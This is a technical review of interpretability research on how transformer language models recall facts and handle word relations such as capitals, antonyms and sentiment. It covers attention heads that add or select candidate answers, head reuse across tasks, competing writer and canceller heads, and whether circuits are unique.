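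Chughtai and colleagues applied this to 106 prompts covering ten relations, including capitals and the makers of products. They sorted the heads by how much the subject's and the relation's tokens each contribute to the correct answer's score. A head is a subject head if the subject's tokens contribute over ten times as much as the relation's, a relation head if the reverse is true, and a mixed head otherwise. They admit the boundary is somewhat arbitrary.

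- Subject heads raise words connected with the subject, largely regardless of the question. One of them still raises "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- Relation heads raise many possible answers, largely regardless of the subject. The strongest one for sports also raises other things that people play, such as "roles" and "violin".
- Mixed heads, such as the one above, do both.
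- MLPs at the final position raise many possible answers to the relation without favouring the correct one. When the prompt asks for the country of the Eiffel Tower, the word they raise most is "Niger".

Chughtai and colleagues tested whether relation heads ignore the subject by swapping the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes. The swap did not hurt the model's performance on average.

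### How adding picks out one answer

Suppose that only five words compete and that the heads add these invented scores:

| Candidate | Relation heads | Subject heads | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| basketball | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| tennis | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| golf | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| NBA | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Chicago | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The relation heads raise every sport and the subject heads raise everything tied to Michael Jordan. Neither group ranks "basketball" first, but it is the only word that gains from both. The softmax makes the effect larger, because adding scores multiplies their exponentials:

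$$P(t) \propto e^{r_t + s_t} = e^{r_t}\, e^{s_t}$$

With the relation heads alone, "basketball" would get a probability of 27%, and with the subject heads alone 29%. Together they give it 75%.

Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive if several parts of the model independently raise the right answer's score, if those parts raise the scores of different sets of words, and if the sets overlap on the right answer. The second condition excludes a model that only adds up copies of the same attention head. The model's rankings are consistent with this account. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, "France" comes first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. "Belgium" fits only the relation, since it is a country, and "Paris" fits only the subject, since the tower is there.

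Across their prompts, subject heads contribute 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%, after leaving out several parts that lower it. Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct contribution to the output, leaving its effects on later layers in place so that backup heads would not compensate. These are the resulting increases in prediction error for three of the relations:

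| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLPs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country to capital | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |
| Product to company | 112% | 578% | 146% | 249% |
| Athlete to sport | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |

Every group matters in these rows, but their relative importance varies widely from row to row. Subject heads hardly matter for sports, presumably because the mixed heads also supply the athlete's sport.

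The account fits larger models less well. In Pythia-6.9B, one relation head raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation's words. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped those words from attending to the name, the head raised the same sports for everyone. Earlier heads had evidently moved facts about the athlete to the word "sport". Attribution by position therefore shows where a head read information, which may not be where that information originated.

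### Does the relation select the attribute?

Geva and colleagues describe the final position as querying the subject's vector for the attribute that the relation specifies. Since the vector at "Japan" is the same for every question, the relation can only affect how much each head attends to it. A question about Japan's capital, for example, could make a head that yields capitals attend more to "Japan" and a head that yields currencies attend less. In a purely additive model, both heads would attend to "Japan" whatever the question.

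Chughtai and colleagues found only a few subject heads whose attention depends on what the prompt asks for, and all of them concern countries. One attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city, so the relation may have some influence on what the heads extract in lookups such as "Japan" to "Tokyo".

A different method gives similar results. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) trained a second model to take a head's output and generate other texts that produce nearly the same output. The output carries the information that those texts have in common. If they all mention footballers but ask different questions about them, the output carries "soccer" but not information about the question.

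Huang and colleagues studied 25 attention heads in the upper half of GPT-2 XL that often contribute to answers. Six carry almost only information about the relation, five carry almost only information about the subject, and the rest vary from prompt to prompt. When a head carries information about the subject, it is usually the subject's main attribute, regardless of the relation in the prompt. On a prompt about a subject's owner, for example, one head carried "related to audio". Different heads sometimes carry different attributes of the same subject. For the economist Joseph Schumpeter, one head carried his profession and another carried his language or nationality.

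Geva and colleagues found that attention in this same model extracts the requested attribute. Huang and colleagues explain the disagreement by pointing out that Geva and colleagues read the output of a whole attention layer. If one head in the layer raises the scores of everything related to the processor "LGA 775" and another raises the scores of all manufacturers, "Intel" will score highest in their sum even though neither head selected it. This would also explain why blocking attention to either the subject or the relation more than halved the extraction rate.

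This result doesn't show that selection is absent. Huang and colleagues warn against strong conclusions because they looked at only 25 of the model's 1,200 heads. They also had to use a loose standard of similarity, because the second model generated too few closely matching texts, and a loose standard can miss finer details such as a weak trace of the question.

They warn that direct logit attribution detects only what a head contributes directly to the output. In a GPT-2 small circuit that completes a sentence with a person's name, they checked whether the name each head carries was among the 30 words whose scores the head raises most. The name was among them in 99.5% of cases for a head that writes the answer, but in none for six heads that act through later heads. For the recall heads in GPT-2 XL, direct logit attribution often detected the same information that they decoded, so the method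 is probably sound there. But a head whose output determines which attribute later heads fetch would be easy to miss.

### Tests in newer models

The order of the stages is well supported. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) patched the final-position vector from one prompt into another in Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-2 and two Llama 3 models, all with at most 8 billion parameters. If the vector comes from a prompt about the language of Japan and goes into one about the capital of France, the output "French" means that only the relation carried over, while "Japanese" means that the whole answer did. At the best middle layer, only the relation carried over in 79% to 86% of such patches. In the late layers, the whole answer carried over.

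In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, patching reliably transferred the relation starting at layer 10 of 32 but did not transfer a different country's answer until layer 20. The gap was 10 to 16 layers across the four models. The country is available much earlier at its own position. When Agarwal replaced the vector for "France" at that position with the one for "Japan", the answer changed in 90% to 100% of cases in the early layers but in only 2% to 4% in the late ones, after the country information had reached the final position.

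These results support Geva and colleagues' account of when information moves, but they don't show whether the model uses selection or addition. With selection, the patched vector would contain a query for languages, which later heads would use to fetch "French". The answer would be the same with addition, where the patched vector already makes every language more likely and later heads add what they extract from "France".

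The role of the early MLPs is less general. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms this role for GPT-style models, but finds that recall in Qwen-based models depends more on attention than on MLPs. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looks for the smallest set of layers the subject's vector must pass through for the model to recall a given fact. These sets often skip layers and leave out most of the model. Enrichment still takes several steps, but it need not build up continuously through the early layers.

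Newer evidence supports selection, in which the relation affects what heads read from the subject. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examines how four open-weight models recall facts that depend on a date. The date changes the vector at the subject's last token, and the relation then changes how much each head reads from that token. Removing what the relation-sensitive heads read there harmed correct predictions. A second route carries the date directly to the final position, where MLPs use it to favor the right answer, and the contributions of the two routes add up. Selection and addition therefore seem to work together, at least for facts that depend on a date.

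Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, provide a weaker hint from Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained linear classifiers to identify which of five relations a text expresses. The classifiers were about 90% accurate when given the outputs of individual heads just before the answer, and about 65% accurate when given only what the heads had read from the subject's last token, compared with 20% for guessing. The relation may influence what the heads read from the subject, but the classifiers could also infer the relation from the subject alone, since a text about an athlete is more likely to express some relations than others.

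### Could adding candidates produce an antonym?

Addition works for capitals because only one word is both a capital and closely tied to Japan. A relation head for antonyms would raise the scores of both "large" and "small", since each is the opposite of something. Both words are also closely tied to "big", so adding the two signals wouldn't single out "small".

Chughtai and colleagues did not test such cases. They left out answers that have synonyms, such as "unsafe" and "dangerous", and mostly used clear categories such as sports and cities. Agarwal's prompts include opposites and comparatives, but the reported results combine them with the other relations. A short calculation not found in these studies suggests that addition alone can't be enough.

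Let $s(x, t)$ be what the cue $x$ adds to the score of $t$, and $r(t)$ what the antonym signal adds. To prefer "small" for "big" and "large" for "little", the model needs

$$r(\text{small}) + s(\text{big}, \text{small}) > r(\text{large}) + s(\text{big}, \text{large})$$

$$r(\text{large}) + s(\text{little}, \text{large}) > r(\text{small}) + s(\text{little}, \text{small})$$

Adding the two lines cancels the antonym signal:

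$$s(\text{big}, \text{small}) + s(\text{little}, \text{large}) > s(\text{big}, \text{large}) + s(\text{little}, \text{small})$$

So the cues themselves must raise the scores of opposites more than those of synonyms. But applying the same steps to the synonym task, with a different $r$, gives the reverse inequality. If a cue adds the same scores in both tasks, as pure subject heads would, the model must get at least one of the four answers wrong. Capitals and currencies avoid this problem because no word is a likely answer to both questions.

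A model that can do both tasks must therefore retrieve different information from the cue depending on the relation. The relation could affect retrieval through attention, an MLP at the last position or, in a list of pairs, the examples that precede the cue. Addition could still help by limiting the candidates to adjectives of size.

Direct logit attribution could test part of this. The vector at "big" is identical in "The word big is the opposite of" and "The word big means the same as". If the information that heads read from it raises the score of "small" relative to "large" by the same amount in both prompts, the heads are adding a contribution that doesn't depend on the relation, and the choice between the two words must happen elsewhere. If the amount changes, the relation is affecting how much the heads attend to "big".

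## Whether each relation has its own circuit

A circuit is a set of model parts and connections that together account for one behaviour. Suppose ten attention heads matter for antonyms. For capitals, the model might rely on ten other heads, or on the same ten with outputs that signal "capital" instead of "opposite". Or the same ten might be active in both tasks but raise the right answer's score in one and lower it in the other.

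Much of the evidence on word relations can't separate these cases. Todd and colleagues take their function vectors from the same heads for every task, so their method assumes shared heads. The lexical task heads of Yang, Li and colleagues overlap a lot between similar tasks but often little between unrelated ones. Studies of other tasks in which researchers also trace the connections show more clearly what sharing looks like.

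### Two copying tasks with mostly the same heads

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. The first is indirect object identification, a standard test in circuit research. For example, a prompt mentions Matthew and Robert together, then continues "Robert gave a ring to", which the model should complete with "Matthew". GPT-2 Medium always ranks the right name above the other. The second task describes three coloured objects on a table and asks for the colour of one. The model always answers with one of the three colours, but it picks the right one only 49.6% of the time.

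They used path patching, a form of activation patching in which the changed value reaches only one chosen destination, such as the output or a particular later head. This shows which heads feed which. On the name task, the steps are roughly these:

1. Some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from "Robert".
3. Mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Matthew", and copy it to the output.

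On the colour task, heads again detect a repeated word (the object in the question) and mover heads again copy the answer. But "content gatherer" heads, rather than inhibition heads, direct the mover heads' attention. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the question through these heads, accuracy fell to 35%, about the level of random guessing among three colours.

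Together, the two circuits contain 32 heads, and 25 of these (78%) are in both. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about 2. Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap. In GPT-2 Small, a circuit that other researchers found for comparing numbers has almost nothing in common with the one for names.

Merullo and colleagues then tried to improve the model's performance on the colour task. Three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to, help with names but not with colours. When they forced these four heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new errors.

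The gain in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The change in the mover heads downstream is more informative. They attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from the circuit for names. The connection from inhibition heads to mover heads therefore works in both tasks, even though the model doesn't use it well in the colour task.

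Both tasks only require copying a word from the prompt. An antonym circuit could share the heads that find the cue, but it would also need something to turn "big" into "small".

### Affirmative and negative sentences

Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, studied tasks that combine finding a word with retrieving something about it. A simplified prompt is "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of", and the answer is "animal". In the negative version, the model must find what Mary does not have. Each prompt starts with one solved example.

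They traced circuits for eight tasks in Vicuna-33B, a model with 60 layers of 52 heads. Five of the tasks ask the model to produce a word, and the other three ask for "Yes" or "No". In the first five, "predicting heads" attend to the right item and output the answer. "Higher-order induction heads" carry information from the solved example's answer to the last position. The table gives each head as its layer and number:

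| Task | Predicting heads | Higher-order induction heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affirmative, country of a city | 26.23 | 11.1, 12.18, 16.10 |
| Affirmative, use of a thing | 25.2 | 15.4, 16.10 |
| Affirmative, kind of thing | 24.6, 28.8, 35.8 | 15.4, 16.10 |
| Negative, name of a city | 25.8, 29.2, 37.23, 40.21, 45.22, 47.41 | 11.1, 15.4, 16.5 |
| Negative, name of a thing | 30.19, 36.47, 46.36 | 15.4, 16.5, 16.17 |

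No predicting head appears in more than one row. Ni and colleagues explain that these heads change with the relation because they retrieve different attributes, but describe the higher-order induction heads as the same across tasks. The lists only partly support this, since heads 11.1 and 15.4 occur in both affirmative and negative tasks, while 16.10 occurs only in affirmative tasks and 16.5 only in negative ones.

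The comparison doesn't isolate negation, because the negative and affirmative tasks also differ in what the model must retrieve. The answer to a negative task is the item itself, such as "apple", while the answer to an affirmative one is the item's kind, use or country. The retrieved relation also can't explain every difference between predicting heads. Both negative tasks only require copying a word, but one set of heads copies cities and an entirely different set copies things. The heads may depend on the type of word as much as on the relation.

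The evidence for separate predicting heads is also weaker than the evidence for the rest of the circuit. Ni and colleagues found these heads by using gradients to estimate the effect of patching. They chose by hand which connections to follow and left out minor branches. They later intervened on several other kinds of head, but not on the predicting heads, because those vary from task to task.

The interventions do support a difference in how the model represents true and false statements. Heads 14.18 and 14.46 are active on the solved example in the affirmative tasks, and heads 14.0 and 15.51 are active on it in the negative tasks. The same four heads help Vicuna answer the yes-or-no questions. Ni and colleagues took 330 of these questions that the model had answered correctly, forced the pair of heads for the wrong answer to be active, and disabled the other pair. This changed 131 of the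 answers.

The results suggest that attribute lookups use shared heads to work out the task and separate heads for the final retrieval. Ni and colleagues list antonyms and synonyms among the relations their framework covers, but none of the eight circuits involves adjectives.

### Changing a word's sentiment

Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026), in *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, studied a task closer to antonyms. They gave GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.2-1B prompts such as "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is", and measured how much each part of the model contributes to predicting "bad" rather than "good".

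In GPT-2, head 5 in layer 7 brings information from the label "Negative" to the last position. Heads 1 and 4 in layer 10 bring information from "good" and raise the score of "good" itself. Two other heads also read from "good" but favour "bad". Nguyen and colleagues conclude that one mechanism preserves the original sentiment word while another changes it, and that the two compete. MLPs contribute much of the change in sentiment in GPT-2, while attention seems to matter more in the other two models.

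They then added "not" to the prompt, so that the right answer to "Negative: This movie is not" was "good". Most of the important heads reversed their effect. Head 1 in layer 10, which had worked against the right answer, now supported it.

A head can switch sides in this way without doing anything differently. Let $a$ be its output and $u_t$ the column of the output matrix for word $t$. Its contribution to the right answer, relative to the wrong one, is

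$$a \cdot (u_{\text{bad}} - u_{\text{good}}) \quad\text{without "not"}, \qquad a \cdot (u_{\text{good}} - u_{\text{bad}}) \quad\text{with it}$$

These are exact opposites if $a$ is the same in both prompts. A head that always copies "good" therefore hurts performance on one task and helps on the other. Calling it an "anti-antonym head" would describe the task more than the head's behavior, which is to copy in both cases.

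To test the heads' influence, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied what a head reads from one position by a factor $\alpha$. Amplifying what head 5 in layer 7 reads from "Negative" favoured the opposite sentiment, and so did reversing the sign of what head 1 in layer 10 reads from "good". Doing both had no more effect than the first alone. In a harder test, GPT-2 had to rewrite whole sentences from film reviews. Amplifying the label raised the share of successful reversals from under 50% to over 90%, with less than a 10% change in how much of the text the model altered. Some values of $\alpha$ were as high as 1,024, so the results are better evidence of what the head can do than of what it normally contributes.

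This task is also easier than producing antonyms. Nguyen and colleagues paired every positive adjective on a short list with every negative one, so the right answer doesn't have to be the opposite of the cue. A model could make negative adjectives more likely after "Negative" and ignore "good". That wouldn't work for finding the opposite of "big", because no label in the prompt marks it.

### Heads that support the answer and heads that oppose it

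The copying heads in GPT-2 oppose the right answer because they promote a word from the prompt. Wang (2026) found in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* that some heads that respond to the task itself also oppose the right answer.

The main experiments use pairs of digits from 0 to 7, each labeled A or B according to a hidden rule. For example, the right answer after "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3," is A, because the rule assigns A when the digits add up to more than 7. "Hierarchical" rules compare the digits with a threshold or with each other, and "modular" rules depend on whether their sum is divisible by some number. Wang tested both types in Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters.

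To find candidates, Wang looked for heads whose direct contribution to the right label depends on the labels in the examples, and added the heads with the largest contributions overall. Each candidate then went through a test with pairs of prompts that end in the same digits but follow different rules. Let $R$ be the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Wang ran the prompt with the other rule, inserted the head's direct contribution from the original prompt, and measured how much of the difference this restored:

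$$d_h = \text{mean}\left[\frac{R_{\text{patched}} - R_{\text{other rule}}}{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{other rule}}}\right]$$

Heads that passed a significance test count as "writers" if $d_h$ is at least 0.05 and as "cancellers" if $d_h$ is −0.05 or lower. The six combinations of model and task had 54 writers and 27 cancellers in total, counting a head twice if it qualified in both tasks.

Wang then removed each group on 500 new prompts by setting the heads' outputs to zero. The middle columns show the average change in $R$:

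| Rules and model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy without cancellers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
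| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

In the first row, 8 of the 14 heads support the right answer and the other 6 oppose it by about as much. Removing all 14 at once would therefore cause no average change in $R$, which might wrongly suggest that the heads have nothing to do with the task.

Ignoring the sign of a head's effect can also make tasks seem to use different heads when they share many of them. Wang ranked all heads by the size of their effect and kept the top 20. On the hierarchical tasks, this list included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. On the modular tasks, it included 16 of the 27 writers but only 1 of the 13 cancellers. Yet both sets of tasks have writers and cancellers, and many of the same heads qualify in each.

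### What zero and mean ablation remove

Removing cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, but these gains are hard to interpret because one of the two labels may be more common, and a model could gain accuracy just by choosing it more often. If all digit pairs and rules are equally likely, always answering "condition not met" would be right 61% of the time on the hierarchical rules and 71% on the modular ones. Before the intervention, the models are right 55% to 61% of the time, and none does better than this fixed answer would.

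Here the difference between zero and mean ablation matters. Let $y$ be 1 when A is right and −1 when B is right. Suppose that a head pushes A above B by $m + v$, where $m$ is the head's average push and $v$ varies from prompt to prompt around zero. Its average direct contribution to the right label is

$$\mathbb{E}[y(m+v)] = m\,\mathbb{E}[y] + \mathbb{E}[y v]$$

Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation keeps $m$ and removes only $v$. The constant push $m$ affects the average whenever one label is correct more often than the other, even though it is unrelated to the rule in the prompt.

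Mean-ablating the cancellers still raised $R$ in all six settings, by 0.09 to 0.29, so the opposition isn't just a constant preference for one label. But the change in accuracy now ranged from −0.2 to +7.4 points. Mean-ablating the writers should lower accuracy, but it raised accuracy on the modular rules by 4.0 to 8.8 points. Mean-ablating both groups brought it to between 64% and 67%. These results are consistent with a model falling back on the more common label when its task signal is weaker. The changes in $R$ under mean ablation are better evidence for two opposed groups than the gains in accuracy.

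Further tests suggest that the cancellers respond to the content of the prompt. They attend less to the example labels than writers do and more to commas and spaces, but for 20 of the 27, most of the effect comes from the examples and the final digits. Wang fixed the attention of the strongest canceller in each setting and shuffled which position supplied which content. This removed 52% to 83% of its direct opposition.

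Copy suppression is one possible explanation for why training would leave a model with heads that make it less accurate. In copy suppression, a head lowers the score of a word that earlier parts of the model predict too strongly. McDougall and colleagues found that this makes a model's probabilities more accurate on ordinary text, but it could still reduce accuracy on a narrow task. In most cases there is a writer in an earlier layer than the canceller, which would fit this explanation, but Wang does not test whether cancellers work this way.

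### From digit rules to antonyms and capitals

The groups kept their effects when Wang moved them from one family of digit rules to the other. For word relations, Wang used only the 410-million-parameter model, with four example pairs per prompt. The test sets contained 60 antonym pairs and 50 country-capital pairs. Removing writers lowered the logit of the right answer in every case. Removing cancellers from the digit tasks had mixed effects:

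- On capitals, the right answer's logit rose by 0.14 or 0.23, depending on which family of rules the group came from.
- On antonyms, removing the cancellers for the modular rules changed it by only 0.03, which is within the margin of error.
- Removing the cancellers for the hierarchical rules lowered it by 1.56 on antonyms.

The same six heads thus push the model away from the right answer on hierarchical rules and capitals but toward it on antonyms. This is the most direct evidence discussed here that different word relations can use the same heads in different ways.

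The three heads in the modular group (11.4, 12.0 and 14.3) are also in the hierarchical group, which adds 10.8, 13.1 and 19.15. Since removing the first three made almost no difference to antonyms, the large effect of removing the hierarchical group must come mostly from the other three or from an interaction between the two sets. Wang found that removing head 11.4 alone lowered the antonym's logit by only 0.07. The cancellers therefore support antonyms as a group, but most of them probably contribute little individually.

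Wang also measures the tasks differently, comparing the right label with the wrong one on the digit rules but reporting only the right answer's logit on word pairs. If the three heads promote adjectives in general, removing them would lower the logits of "small", "large" and "big" together, and the model might choose the same answer as before. Comparing the logits of "small" and "large" would show whether the heads help select the opposite.

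These heads may also differ from the ones that make up function vectors. Wang selected them by a different method, and Todd and colleagues' ranking keeps only the heads with the highest positive scores, which would tend to exclude cancellers. Wang acknowledges that it is still unknown whether the two selections overlap.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Saying that antonyms and capitals have distinct circuits assumes that each relation has a single circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that this assumption is wrong. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are its heads and MLPs and whose edges are the connections between them. An optimizer looks for a small set of edges that can do the task while all other edges carry zeros, then searches again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first set.

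For the task with two names in GPT-2, the search produced two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each set gave the right name 100% of the time, but they had only 96 edges in common, or 4.1% of their union. That is about twice the overlap of two random sets of this size. Grammar tasks and a task on documentation for computer code gave similar results, with overlaps of 5% to 11%. The sets found by twenty searches on the name task had 11 edges in common.

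The two sets still don't behave like independent mechanisms that can replace each other. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first set, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance for two names. The rest of the model still contained 93% of the second set's edges, which had been enough for 100% accuracy when the remaining edges carried nothing. The search partly selects for this outcome, because it penalises sets whose removal leaves a working model. But the result means that a set of edges can perform a task in isolation without performing it in the intact model.

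The same point applies to the smallest set they found, which reaches 86.7% with three edges. These run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. None of them feeds the inputs that determine where the head attends, so it must attend to all positions equally. It could then solve the task by counting. The wrong name occurs twice in the prompt and the right one once, so a head that lowers the score of every name it attends to will lower the wrong one more. GPT-2 contains heads that lower the scores of names. If this head is one of them, the three edges solve the task by a shortcut that has little to do with how the full model attends to the two names.

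Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the output, then choosing a circuit means choosing which contributions to add up. There are so many possible subsets of edges that some very different ones must give nearly the same total. This makes it plausible that circuits are not unique, but it only shows that two circuits match each other. The theorem assumes that they also match the full model.

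How many circuits pass also depends on how much of the model's behaviour they have to reproduce. Another search method, Edge Pruning, produced pairs of circuits that overlapped by as little as 6% when they only had to choose the right name. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34%. Far more antonym circuits would probably pass if they only had to rank "small" above "big" than if they also had to reproduce the model's scores for "little" and "tiny".

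Overlap is also much higher for nodes than for edges, so the circuits differ more in how their parts connect than in which parts they contain. Most work on word relations compares lists of heads, which are nodes. The finding is still a reason to be cautious about such lists, particularly since Nam and colleagues found that repeated searches on one task often kept different heads.

A fair test of whether two relations have distinct circuits would need repeated searches for each relation. Two circuits for antonyms should overlap more than a circuit for antonyms does with one for capitals:

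$$\text{overlap}(\text{antonym}_1, \text{antonym}_2) > \text{overlap}(\text{antonym}_1, \text{capital}_1)$$

If the two sides were about equal, a low overlap between antonyms and capitals would reflect the search method and not the relations. Chen and colleagues did not test word relations, and the other four studies report one circuit or list of heads per task.

### The missing circuit for comparatives

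None of these five studies traces how a model gets from "big" to "bigger". The linear maps that reproduce GPT-J's comparatives don't identify which parts of the model produce them. Elhelo and Geva's removal tests show that some attention heads matter, but not how those heads connect or what the MLPs contribute.

The circuit GPT-2 Small uses to judge which number is greater doesn't explain how a model forms comparatives. To answer "bigger" after "hot: hotter, tall: taller, big:", a model has to produce the right form of an adjective, but it doesn't have to compare any sizes.

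A study of comparatives could start with that prompt and its antonym counterpart, "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", and trace the connections that determine whether the model answers "bigger" or "small". It should include irregular adjectives such as "good", to see whether the same connections produce "better".
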